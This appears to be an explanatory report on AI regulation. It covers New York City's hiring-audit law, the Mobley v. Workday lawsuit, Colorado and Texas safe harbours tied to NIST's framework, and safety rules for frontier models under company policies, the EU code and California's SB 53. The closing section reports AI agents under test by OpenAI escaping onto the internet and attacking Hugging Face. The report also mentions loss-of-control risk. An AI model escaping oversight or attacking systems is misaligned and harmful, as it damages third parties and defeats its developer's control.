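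An auditor can also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Pooling helps when samples are small, but it can create a disparity or conceal one. ISO/IEC's report on bias lists this effect, Simpson's paradox, as a source of data bias. The table gives an example with two employers.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse company | 48 of 80 (60%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | Above 1 |
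| Law office | 4 of 20 (20%) | 20 of 80 (25%) | Above 1 |
| Both together | 52 of 100 (52%) | 33 of 100 (33%) | 0.63 |

Women do better than men at both employers, but the combined ratio suggests strong adverse impact because most of the women applied to the employer where few applicants of either sex succeeded. With other numbers, a pooled audit could also make a biased employer look fair.

Suppose Elena moves to New York and applies for an office job. She could read the notice, find the audit and learn how women as a group fared, but not how the software scored her or whether it made a mistake. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the city's rules do not require the employer to offer one. The law preserves any right she already has to sue, but it does not expressly let her sue over a missing audit.

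### Two attempts to measure compliance

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) examined how employers responded to the law. For the study, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and recorded what an ordinary job seeker could find. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

These numbers suggest that few employers obeyed the law, but they could also mean that it covered few of them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer that counts its software as one factor among several can decide that the law does not apply. The share of covered employers that had published an audit would be below 5 per cent if all 391 used covered tools, but 90 per cent if only 20 did. Outsiders cannot tell these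 situations apart, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

They also found that nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The software may produce results that even, but employers with lower ratios had good reason to keep them private, because publishing them could lead to lawsuits. An employer could avoid publishing a low ratio by dropping the tool, which would be a success for the law, or by deciding that the law didn't cover the tool. The published ratios therefore cannot show how hiring software performs in general.

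The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined enforcement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. The comptroller's staff examined 32 companies as well and found 17 possible breaches that the department had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Some of the companies might have argued successfully that their tools were exempt, but a few borderline cases would not explain a difference of 17 to 1.

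DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) notes that the comptroller's December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective". In a statement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the comptroller said the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. An applicant most needs an authority to step in when this happens. If Elena never receives a notice, she does not know she has anything to complain about, so a department that waits for complaints will rarely hear of the worst offenders.

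Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department committed to most of the recommendations. More inspections would raise the number of published audits, but the department would also need a way to find out which employers use covered tools. A public register like the British one for government algorithms would help. A narrower exemption would also help, because employers currently first decide for themselves whether they have to publish anything.

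### Suing under discrimination law

Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, a large supplier of personnel software, relies on federal laws on race, age and disability discrimination and does not depend on an audit or a technical standard. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued in February 2023. According to Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday’s AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, he says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's tools and was rejected every time.

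Workday was not one of the employers that had turned him down, so the court first had to decide whether he could sue it. It held that Workday was not an employment agency, because it did not recruit candidates for employers. But it accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent, because they had plausibly given it their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. If the argument succeeds at trial, a supplier will be answerable to applicants it has never dealt with.

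In May 2025, the court let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) stresses that Mobley only had to meet a low bar. He needed to allege a common policy, and the court found one in the use of Workday's recommendation system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". Other applicants aged 40 and over could join until 7 March 2026, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*.

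Workday has since argued that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have taken that view, but the California district court hearing Mobley's case decided the opposite in 2017. The judge refused to dismiss the claim. A higher court could still disagree, which would end the part of the case that covers the most people.

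In the latest reported ruling, in June 2026, the judge decided that Workday must face the claims under California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening* (2026). Workday, which is based in California, had argued that the state's civil rights laws did not apply to the dispute. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reported that the judge called this argument "odd" at a hearing because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of all fifty states instead. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

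The withdrawal of the federal guidelines should have little effect on the collective age claim. The guidelines, as published in the Code of Federal Regulations, never covered age, and the Office of Legal Counsel expressly excluded age claims from its opinion. Mobley's race claim is more vulnerable, because Workday can cite the opinion's broad view of what counts as a business justification.

### What an audit could prove in court

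A bias audit could help Mobley with the first step of a disparate-impact claim, which is to connect a disparity to a particular practice. Suppose an expert analyses Workday's records and finds that the software recommended 40 per cent of applicants under 40 but only 30 per cent of those aged 40 or over. With tens of thousands of applicants in each group, chance would not plausibly explain the ratio of 0.75 between those rates. Workday could not easily blame recruiters for the disparity, because the expert measured what the software recommended rather than whom employers hired.

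An audit under Local Law 144 would not supply this figure, because the law requires ratios only for sex, race and ethnicity. Mobley's lawyers would have to get the data from Workday through the court. They can do that because he has sued, but a job seeker who has only read the published audits cannot demand anything more.

The ratio would not settle the case either. Under the age discrimination law, a company can defend a practice by showing that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age. Workday might show that the software favoured people with recent experience of a certain program, and that employers had good reason to want that experience. The expert could not test this defence with an audit that contained only selection rates, and would need to know which features the software used and how well they predicted job performance.

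Workday could use an audit with ratios close to 1 as evidence that its software does not disadvantage the groups examined. That evidence would be strong if the auditor had used real applicants for comparable jobs and counted the people the software put forward, but weak if the auditor had pooled very different employers or had only compared scores with the median. A good average across all customers would not rule out discrimination at one of them. Local Law 144 also gives companies that comply with it no safe harbour from discrimination claims.

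An employer that publishes a low ratio and changes nothing also risks a claimant arguing that it knew about the disparity for a year and did not look for an alternative. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to hide such results by giving employers limited protection while they correct a problem they have disclosed. They could also discourage silence, for instance by letting a court presume a disparity when an employer has failed to carry out a required audit. Elena could then use the missing audit as evidence in her own claim, instead of hoping that the city notices it.

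## The NIST risk framework as a legal defence in US states

The AI laws that Colorado and Texas passed gave companies a safe harbour, unlike New York City's Local Law 144. A company accused of breaking either law could defend itself partly by showing that it had followed guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. Colorado repealed its version before it took effect, but the Texas defence has been available since January 2026.

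### What the framework asks organisations to do

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, published on 26 January 2023, is voluntary and meant for organisations of any size in any sector. It divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions.

- **Govern:** the company decides who is responsible for the software's risks and sets its policies.
- **Map:** it works out how landlords use the scores and whom they could harm. It might notice that the software can attach a stranger's eviction record to an applicant with the same name.
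- **Measure:** it tests how often this happens.
- **Manage:** it decides which risks to deal with first, and how.

An online summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, counts 19 categories and 72 subcategories under these functions. They describe results, such as that an organisation has tested its system for bias and documented the findings. They do not set an acceptable level of bias, because NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate.

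The screening company might find that 2 per cent of its reports contain someone else's record, decide that a better matching method would cost too much, and document that decision. It would then have governed, mapped, measured and managed the risk. A critic could call the decision careless but could not name a requirement that the company had breached. NIST has no power to enforce the framework and does not certify that anyone follows it.

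NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It covers twelve risks, including confabulation, in which a system confidently states invented facts. A landlord who asks a chatbot to summarise an applicant's references runs that risk.

NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. One category under "govern" in version 1.0 concerns diversity and inclusion in the workforce, so the revision will probably change or delete it. The instruction does not mention harmful bias, which the framework treats separately. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* announces an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. Another draft profile covers cybersecurity for AI, and KPMG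 expects that regulators may use it as a benchmark although it is voluntary.

### Colorado's offer to companies

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to AI systems that made decisions about housing, jobs, loans and other important matters, or were a substantial factor in them. Developers and deployers had to "use reasonable care" to protect people from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The Act defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, age or limited English.

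Deployers also needed a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable document. A deployer that had such a programme and met the Act's other duties, including yearly impact assessments, gained a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care, so the attorney general would have had to prove otherwise.

A company that had broken the law could still plead an affirmative defence, which the accused has to prove. It had to show that it "discovers and cures a violation" through internal review, adversarial testing or feedback it had encouraged from users. It also had to be "otherwise in compliance with" both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an equivalent.

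NIST's framework sets no threshold for compliance, so it is hard to say what complying with it would have meant. A judge might have asked whether the company had seriously worked through the four functions. The attorney general had the power to write rules on the matter, but without such rules, well-kept records might have been enough to show compliance.

The Act referred to the latest version of the framework, so any revision by NIST, even one ordered by the White House, would have changed the terms of the defence without a vote in Colorado. The Texas law has the same feature.

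Lawyers at Shook, Hardy & Bacon told companies in *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law* that the presumptions and the defence were "strong safe harbors". However, these protections applied only in cases brought by the attorney general, who had exclusive authority to enforce the Act. Individuals could not sue under the Act, but a tenant could still sue under an older discrimination law, and the company could not have used the presumptions or the defence in that case.

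### Repeal before the first case

The duties were due to start on 1 February 2026. In August 2025, the legislature postponed them to 30 June 2026 after businesses complained that compliance was complicated, according to BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024, since updated). Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the Act in federal court. On 27 April 2026, the court temporarily blocked enforcement, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. The attorney general also promised not to enforce the Act while its replacement was pending, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

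On 14 May, the governor signed that replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). It drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk programme and the impact assessments, and does not mention NIST or ISO. No company used the 2024 defence, so nobody knows how a court would have applied it.

The new law focuses on what companies tell people and what people can then request. Like the 2024 Act, it does not protect companies from claims under other laws, and it explicitly states that compliance "does not constitute a defense" to them. If a screening system contributes to unlawful discrimination, its developer and the landlord can both be liable, each in proportion to their fault. A contract cannot make one of them pay damages for the other's discrimination.

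The law is due to apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027, but *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) warns that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. In October, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described enforcement as suspended because of the suit. The attorney general had scheduled a hearing for 26 October on the detailed rules, which the legislature wants in place by the start date.

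### The Texas defence

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class", but a disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself" to prove that intent. DLA Piper's *Texas adopts the Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) describes this more demanding test as part of an attempt to be friendlier to innovation.

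Only the attorney general can sue a company under the Act, and must first give it 60 days to correct the violation. A company that corrects it, documents the correction and changes its policies faces no lawsuit. Otherwise, penalties paid to the state range from 10,000 to 12,000 dollars for a violation the company could have corrected, and from 80,000 to 200,000 dollars for one it could not.

The Texas Legislature also created a presumption that everyone used reasonable care, whether or not they followed any framework. This is puzzling because the prohibitions depend on intent and do not set a duty of care. The presumption may be left over from an earlier approach closer to Colorado's.

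The Act gives companies that follow NIST narrower protection than law firms and news reports often describe. A defendant escapes liability if it "discovers a violation" in one of several ways. If it discovers the violation through an internal review, the defence applies only if it also "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. If it discovers the violation through testing or someone's feedback, it does not need to follow a framework. The defence also does not expressly require the company to correct the violation, which Colorado's did.

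The choice of the generative AI profile is odd for a law that covers every kind of AI. A tenant-screening company with an ordinary scoring model would more naturally use NIST's main framework, which should count as another recognised framework.

### A tenant with someone else's eviction record

Suppose Elena moves to Denver and applies to rent from a landlord who has 900 flats. The landlord uses the screening company's software, which attaches the eviction record of another woman with the same name to Elena's application. Her score falls below the landlord's cut-off, and he rejects her.

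Under Colorado's 2024 Act, the wrong record alone would not have been algorithmic discrimination, since such a mistake can happen to anyone. But suppose the software makes this mistake for 4 per cent of Hispanic applicants and 1 per cent of others, because it matches people by name and some surnames are more common than others. The attorney general could have argued that the companies had failed to use reasonable care. The companies could have answered with the presumption or, after correcting the matching method, with the NIST defence.

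The Act would have entitled Elena to the main reasons for the refusal, a chance to correct the record, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. She would not have had to prove discrimination, but she could not have sued under the Act if the landlord had ignored these rights.

Her position under the 2026 law is similar in some respects. The landlord has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in it. Elena can ask for the name of the software, its developer, and the types and sources of the data used. She can have the eviction record corrected, but not the score, and can request a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to overturn the decision and must not simply defer to the score.

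The 30 days are a serious weakness in a rental market. The landlord may have let the flat to someone else before Elena learns about the mistake, and he does not have to keep it free during a review. The correction would mostly help with her next application, provided the screening company also corrects its own file.

If the same thing happens in Houston, the landlord does not have to tell Elena that he used AI. She can complain through the attorney general's website, and the attorney general can then demand information about the software. But neither company intended to discriminate, so there is no violation and neither needs the NIST defence.

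The defence matters only if someone acted deliberately. Suppose a manager at the screening company had set the software to mark down Hispanic surnames. If the company's internal review uncovers this, and the company substantially follows NIST's profile, it can plead the defence. If Elena's complaint had alerted the company, it could also try to use the defence to escape the penalty, because the Act accepts feedback from any "person who believes a violation has occurred".

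| | Colorado, 2024 Act (never in force) | Colorado, 2026 Act (due January 2027) | Texas (since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may sue under it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Unintended discrimination | Covered by the duty of reasonable care | Left to existing discrimination law | Not covered |
| What the company can plead | Presumption of reasonable care; discovery and cure, plus NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent | Correction within 60 days in most cases, until 2030 | Correction within 60 days; discovery of the violation, with NIST or an equivalent if through internal review |
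| What Elena receives | Reasons, correction, appeal | Explanation, correction, human review if commercially reasonable | A complaint form |

Elena could not get compensation under any of the three laws, so she would have to use older statutes. A company that compiles tenant reports from court records usually falls under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which requires reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible. The landlord must tell Elena which company supplied the report. She can dispute the eviction record, and the company normally has 30 days to investigate. She can also sue the company over careless procedures and recover her losses. The company could cite its work under NIST's framework as evidence of care, but the Act does not make this a defence. If Elena can show discrimination, she can also sue under housing law.

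### Who benefits from a safe harbour

Critics object that a safe harbour turns a voluntary text into a legal defence for companies. A company chooses how to apply the framework, keeps the records and later shows them to a court. The tenant cannot rely on the same framework to show that the company did too little. In the Texas case, the company avoids a penalty, and Elena gets neither the flat nor any money.

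The objection is right about what she gains from these laws but overstates what she loses. Both states limited their defences to cases brought by the state, so she kept any claims she already had. Her loss is indirect, because a company that fears the attorney general less has less reason to prevent the next mistake.

Supporters reply that the protection rewards companies for work they would otherwise skip. Vote Smart's *SB 24-205*, a summary of the Colorado bill, says that it "incentivizes" risk management. This is a good argument, because a company that tests its software for bias may produce evidence against itself, and so may prefer not to test. Colorado's defence gave companies a reason to test, because it protected only those that found and corrected a violation. However, the Act did not define what counted as a cure. Improving the matching method would protect future applicants, but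 it is unclear whether the company would also have had to reconsider Elena.

The value of the defence depends on the liability the company avoids. Suppose a proper risk programme costs the screening company 150,000 dollars a year, and the chance that the attorney general takes it to court in any year is 1 per cent. The programme pays for itself through the defence only if the company would otherwise face penalties of at least 15 million dollars, since 1 per cent of 15 million is 150,000. At the Texas maximum of 200,000 dollars for a violation that the company cannot correct, reaching that sum would take 75 violations.

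Colorado's budget suggests that the chance of a case may be low there too. To implement the 2026 law, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation.

A defence against private lawsuits would be a stronger incentive. Ohio introduced one for cybersecurity in 2018. If a company's security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's separate cybersecurity framework, the company has a defence to tort claims (civil claims for harm, including negligence) that poor security caused a data breach. Since a large breach can lead to claims from thousands of customers, the defence may be worth far more than protection from an occasional state penalty. But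 customers harmed by the breach can lose their claims as a result.

The claim that safe harbours make companies more careful is plausible but unproven, and there is little evidence that Ohio's law improved security. Most lawsuits over data breaches end in dismissal or settlement before a court tests such a defence. Breach counts are also an unreliable measure, because companies with better security may prevent more breaches but also detect more. A convincing study would compare similar companies in Ohio and elsewhere, before and after 2018, and examine their security measures as well as their reported breaches.

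Lawmakers could improve the exchange by requiring a company that wants the defence to contact the people its mistake affected, decide their cases again, and compensate them where a new decision comes too late. Elena would then benefit whenever the company used the defence.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state AI laws. A president cannot repeal them by executive order, but can direct federal agencies to oppose them. President Trump did so in December 2025 with an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

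In July 2026, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a Trump administration proposal had singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had repealed two months earlier.

The most developed attempt in Congress is a draft bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released on 4 June. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours. The bill would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Most of Elena's rights in Colorado would probably survive under that wording, because they concern how a landlord uses software, but the developer's duty to document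 the software would be at greater risk.

The courts have also not settled how far states may regulate AI. The Justice Department backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September, a federal judge refused to suspend the ban, and xAI appealed (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The judge relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing and the absence of irreparable harm, so the ruling leaves that question largely open.

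By the end of November 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws, but Texas had prepared for the possibility. In a letter filed with *H.B. No. 149* (2025), Governor Abbott told state agencies to protect their federal funding if Congress ever banned state enforcement of AI rules. Such a ban could end cases brought by the attorneys general of both states, but Elena could still sue the screening company under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which is a federal law.

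## Safety rules for the most capable AI models

A tenant-screening model does one job, so a legislature can at least specify the decision it should get right. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, do many jobs, including writing letters, programming software and, increasingly, operating computers on their own. Their developers and several governments worry most about a few very large harms. A model might help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks, or it might act in ways its developer can no longer control.

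Neither SC 42 nor JTC 21 has published safety requirements for the most capable AI models. The companies that build these models have written most of the existing rules. The EU and California now require the largest developers to write such rules and follow them, but only public authorities can enforce this requirement.

### Two specifications still in draft

SC 42 is preparing a technical specification, TS 25568, on systems that generate text, images and other content. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2026) is meant to cover where the risks come from, who faces them, and how to analyse and treat them. The draft reached the committee stage on 8 May 2026, and ISO still lists it as in development. It will offer only guidance, and because it applies to small image generators as well as to models that can find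 unknown software flaws, it is unlikely to cover the latter in depth.

The TS 22440 series will contain requirements, but for a different kind of product. It covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system reacting correctly, such as a sensor that stops a saw when a hand comes near. Part 1 contains requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. Engineers in this field are used to strict numerical limits. Under IEC 61508, their main standard, a continuously operating safety function at the second-highest level must have less than one dangerous failure per ten million hours.

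An engineer can work to a number like that because the saw has a known dangerous state and a known remedy. Millions of people can ask a chatbot anything, so nobody can list every dangerous answer in advance. TS 22440 will therefore matter to a manufacturer that puts AI in a saw, but hardly to a company that trains a general-purpose model. ETSI's security baseline does apply to such a company, but it mainly covers attacks on the model rather than harm the model does to others.

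### The companies' own frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. In most of these frameworks, the company describes a dangerous ability and tests each new model for it. If the model has the ability, or the company cannot rule it out, the company must put stricter safeguards in place before release. The point at which stricter safeguards are required is called a capability threshold.

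Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. One of its thresholds was a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In a trial in 2025, participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent on average, against 25 per cent for those who had only the internet. Anthropic decided that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. It released the model with filters that block dangerous answers and with stronger protection against theft of the model.

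The threshold worked here because it made the company spend money on safeguards that it could otherwise have put off. The original policy also covered the harder case in which the safeguards are not ready. Anthropic had promised to pause training more powerful models until the safeguards were in place.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause. The new version of its policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and places a pause mainly in the second group. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. It added that tests often cannot show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that no company can achieve the strongest security measures without a government's help. It committed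 instead to publishing safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks, with outside review of some of the reports.

Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, welcomed the greater openness. But he warned that without firm thresholds the danger could grow slowly, with no single moment that causes alarm. Other critics argued that a promise to stop matters most when competitors carry on, because that is when a company is most tempted to break it.

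Anthropic is probably right that a lone pause would achieve little if its rivals were only months behind and ignored it. But every other developer can make the same argument, and if all of them accept it, none will pause. OpenAI had already reserved a similar freedom in April 2025. Its Preparedness Framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly.

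Anthropic could change the policy without the agreement of anyone outside its own structure. Its board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors and has no financial stake in the company. An ISO committee, by contrast, would have to put the new text to a vote of its national members before deleting a requirement. Someone who had relied on Anthropic's promise to pause, for instance by choosing Claude over a rival, had no vote on the change and almost certainly no legal claim.

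### The EU code of practice

The AI Act treats the most capable general-purpose models separately from the high-risk systems for which JTC 21 is writing standards. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2025, the provider of such a model has had to test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

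The code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, describes how a provider can meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which contains ten commitments. A provider has to write a framework and examine at least four risks (chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control). Before releasing each model, it also has to send a report on it to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models.

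The provider also defines risk tiers, decides which tier is acceptable and justifies the choice. The draft standard on robustness testing likewise lets companies set their own threshold, but for the most capable models the AI Office sees the justification and can object to it.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. A signatory may use the code to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission can take the signatory's commitments into account when setting a fine. Meta has the same duties under the Act but has to show in some other way that it meets them. Signing does not create a presumption of conformity, which the Act reserves for harmonised standards, and no such standards exist for these models.

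For the first year, until 2 August 2026, the Commission could not punish breaches. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrections and impose fines, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, and the Commission can also restrict access to a model.

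The Office quickly used the mildest of these powers, sending providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It is less certain that the Office can use the others to full effect. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, who have to examine models from companies with far larger technical staffs (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

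Anyone can report a suspected breach to the AI Office through an online complaint tool, and people who work with a provider have a separate confidential channel. If Elena believes that a chatbot manipulated her into emptying her savings account, she can report it to an authority with real powers. The Office must take complaints into account, but the Act does not entitle her to a decision on her case or to compensation.

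### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than 500 million dollars in yearly revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's figure. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company sets its thresholds, reduces catastrophic risks, and incorporates national and international standards and the industry's best practices.

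The last item gives technical standards a place in the law without making any of them compulsory. No standard exists for these models, so a company can refer to more general documents such as NIST's risk framework or ISO/IEC 42001. But if it writes in its own framework that it follows a particular standard, it must do so, because departing from the framework violates SB 53. A voluntary standard can therefore become binding only on a company that chose to promise it, which gives cautious companies a reason to promise as little as possible.

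OpenAI's experience supports that advice. In May 2026, it published a Frontier Governance Framework under which it assigns every new model a tier from one to three for each of the four risks in the EU code. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI has broken SB 53 at least three times this year. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI published no tiers for its GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

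OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and said the newer document explained how those practices fit specific legal requirements. That answer is weakest for loss of control, because the older framework has no category for it. Even so, a vague promise to "assess risks appropriately" would have been much harder for the watchdog to check. The watchdog's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Forlini that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

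Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, and a separate framework covers compliance with SB 53, so dropping the promise to pause did not in itself break California law. A company that changes its SB 53 framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's approval.

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to 1 million dollars per violation. That is 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for the smallest company within the main rules, and 0.01 per cent for a company with revenue of 10 billion dollars. The EU could fine the larger company up to 300 million dollars, and California would have to prove 300 violations to reach that sum.

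| | Company framework alone | EU AI Act and code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | The company | The company, subject to the AI Office's objections | The company |
| Who can lower it | The company | The company, which must inform the AI Office | The company, which must publish its reasons |
| Maximum penalty | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
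| Who enforces it | Nobody | AI Office | Attorney general |
| What an affected person can do | Complain to the company | Complain to the AI Office | Complain to the attorney general |

Company employees are better placed under SB 53 than the public, because some can sue if their employer punishes them for reporting a danger. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed this group. The protection now mainly covers staff who manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who notices the same danger may not have it. Winshell (2025) also reports, in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, that the bill lost provisions on liability after lobbying by the technology industry.

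Supporters see the law as a way to collect evidence before writing stricter rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a bargain in which companies design their own safeguards and the government checks their claims. This makes sense where the companies know more than any regulator, but the checking is still the weaker part of the arrangement. The report accepts that California must become better able to evaluate models and make sure it hears about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

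### How researchers have scored the companies

Several research groups have checked what companies promise and whether they keep their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) turned eight commitments that companies had made to the US government in 2023 into a detailed scoring scheme, then graded 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was just over 50 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. On protecting models against theft, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

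A company that scored zero may have had good security for its models and published nothing about it, sometimes for sensible reasons. The study therefore measures how well outsiders can check a promise, which is only indirect evidence of whether the company kept it.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 52 per cent. Almost none of the companies had stated in numbers how much risk they would accept, or at what level of AI capability they would pause development.

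The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. Nuclear engineers have decades of data on pump failures, but there are no comparable records for AI models released last year. The 52 per cent figure is harder to excuse, because it is based only on practices that at least one competitor had already adopted. After the study appeared, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which moved a leading company further from one of the practices the researchers had found missing.

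The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger AI regulation, publishes an index that also covers what companies do. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies using 35 indicators, including published test results and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI did best, with a C+ each. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of future systems that are more capable than people. The grades depend on the experts' judgement, and a panel less worried about such systems might have given higher grades. But all three studies, using different methods, found large gaps even at the leading companies.

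### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

The two laws treated the incident differently. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the AI Act required OpenAI to report it, and note that the company did inform the AI Office. But Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, according to 高. Both accounts can be true if the notice to the Office came after the post or reached only a few officials.

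California said that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under the Act, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A company normally doesn't have to report a break-in that damages only computer systems unless it causes a catastrophe, such as a billion dollars of damage. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it.

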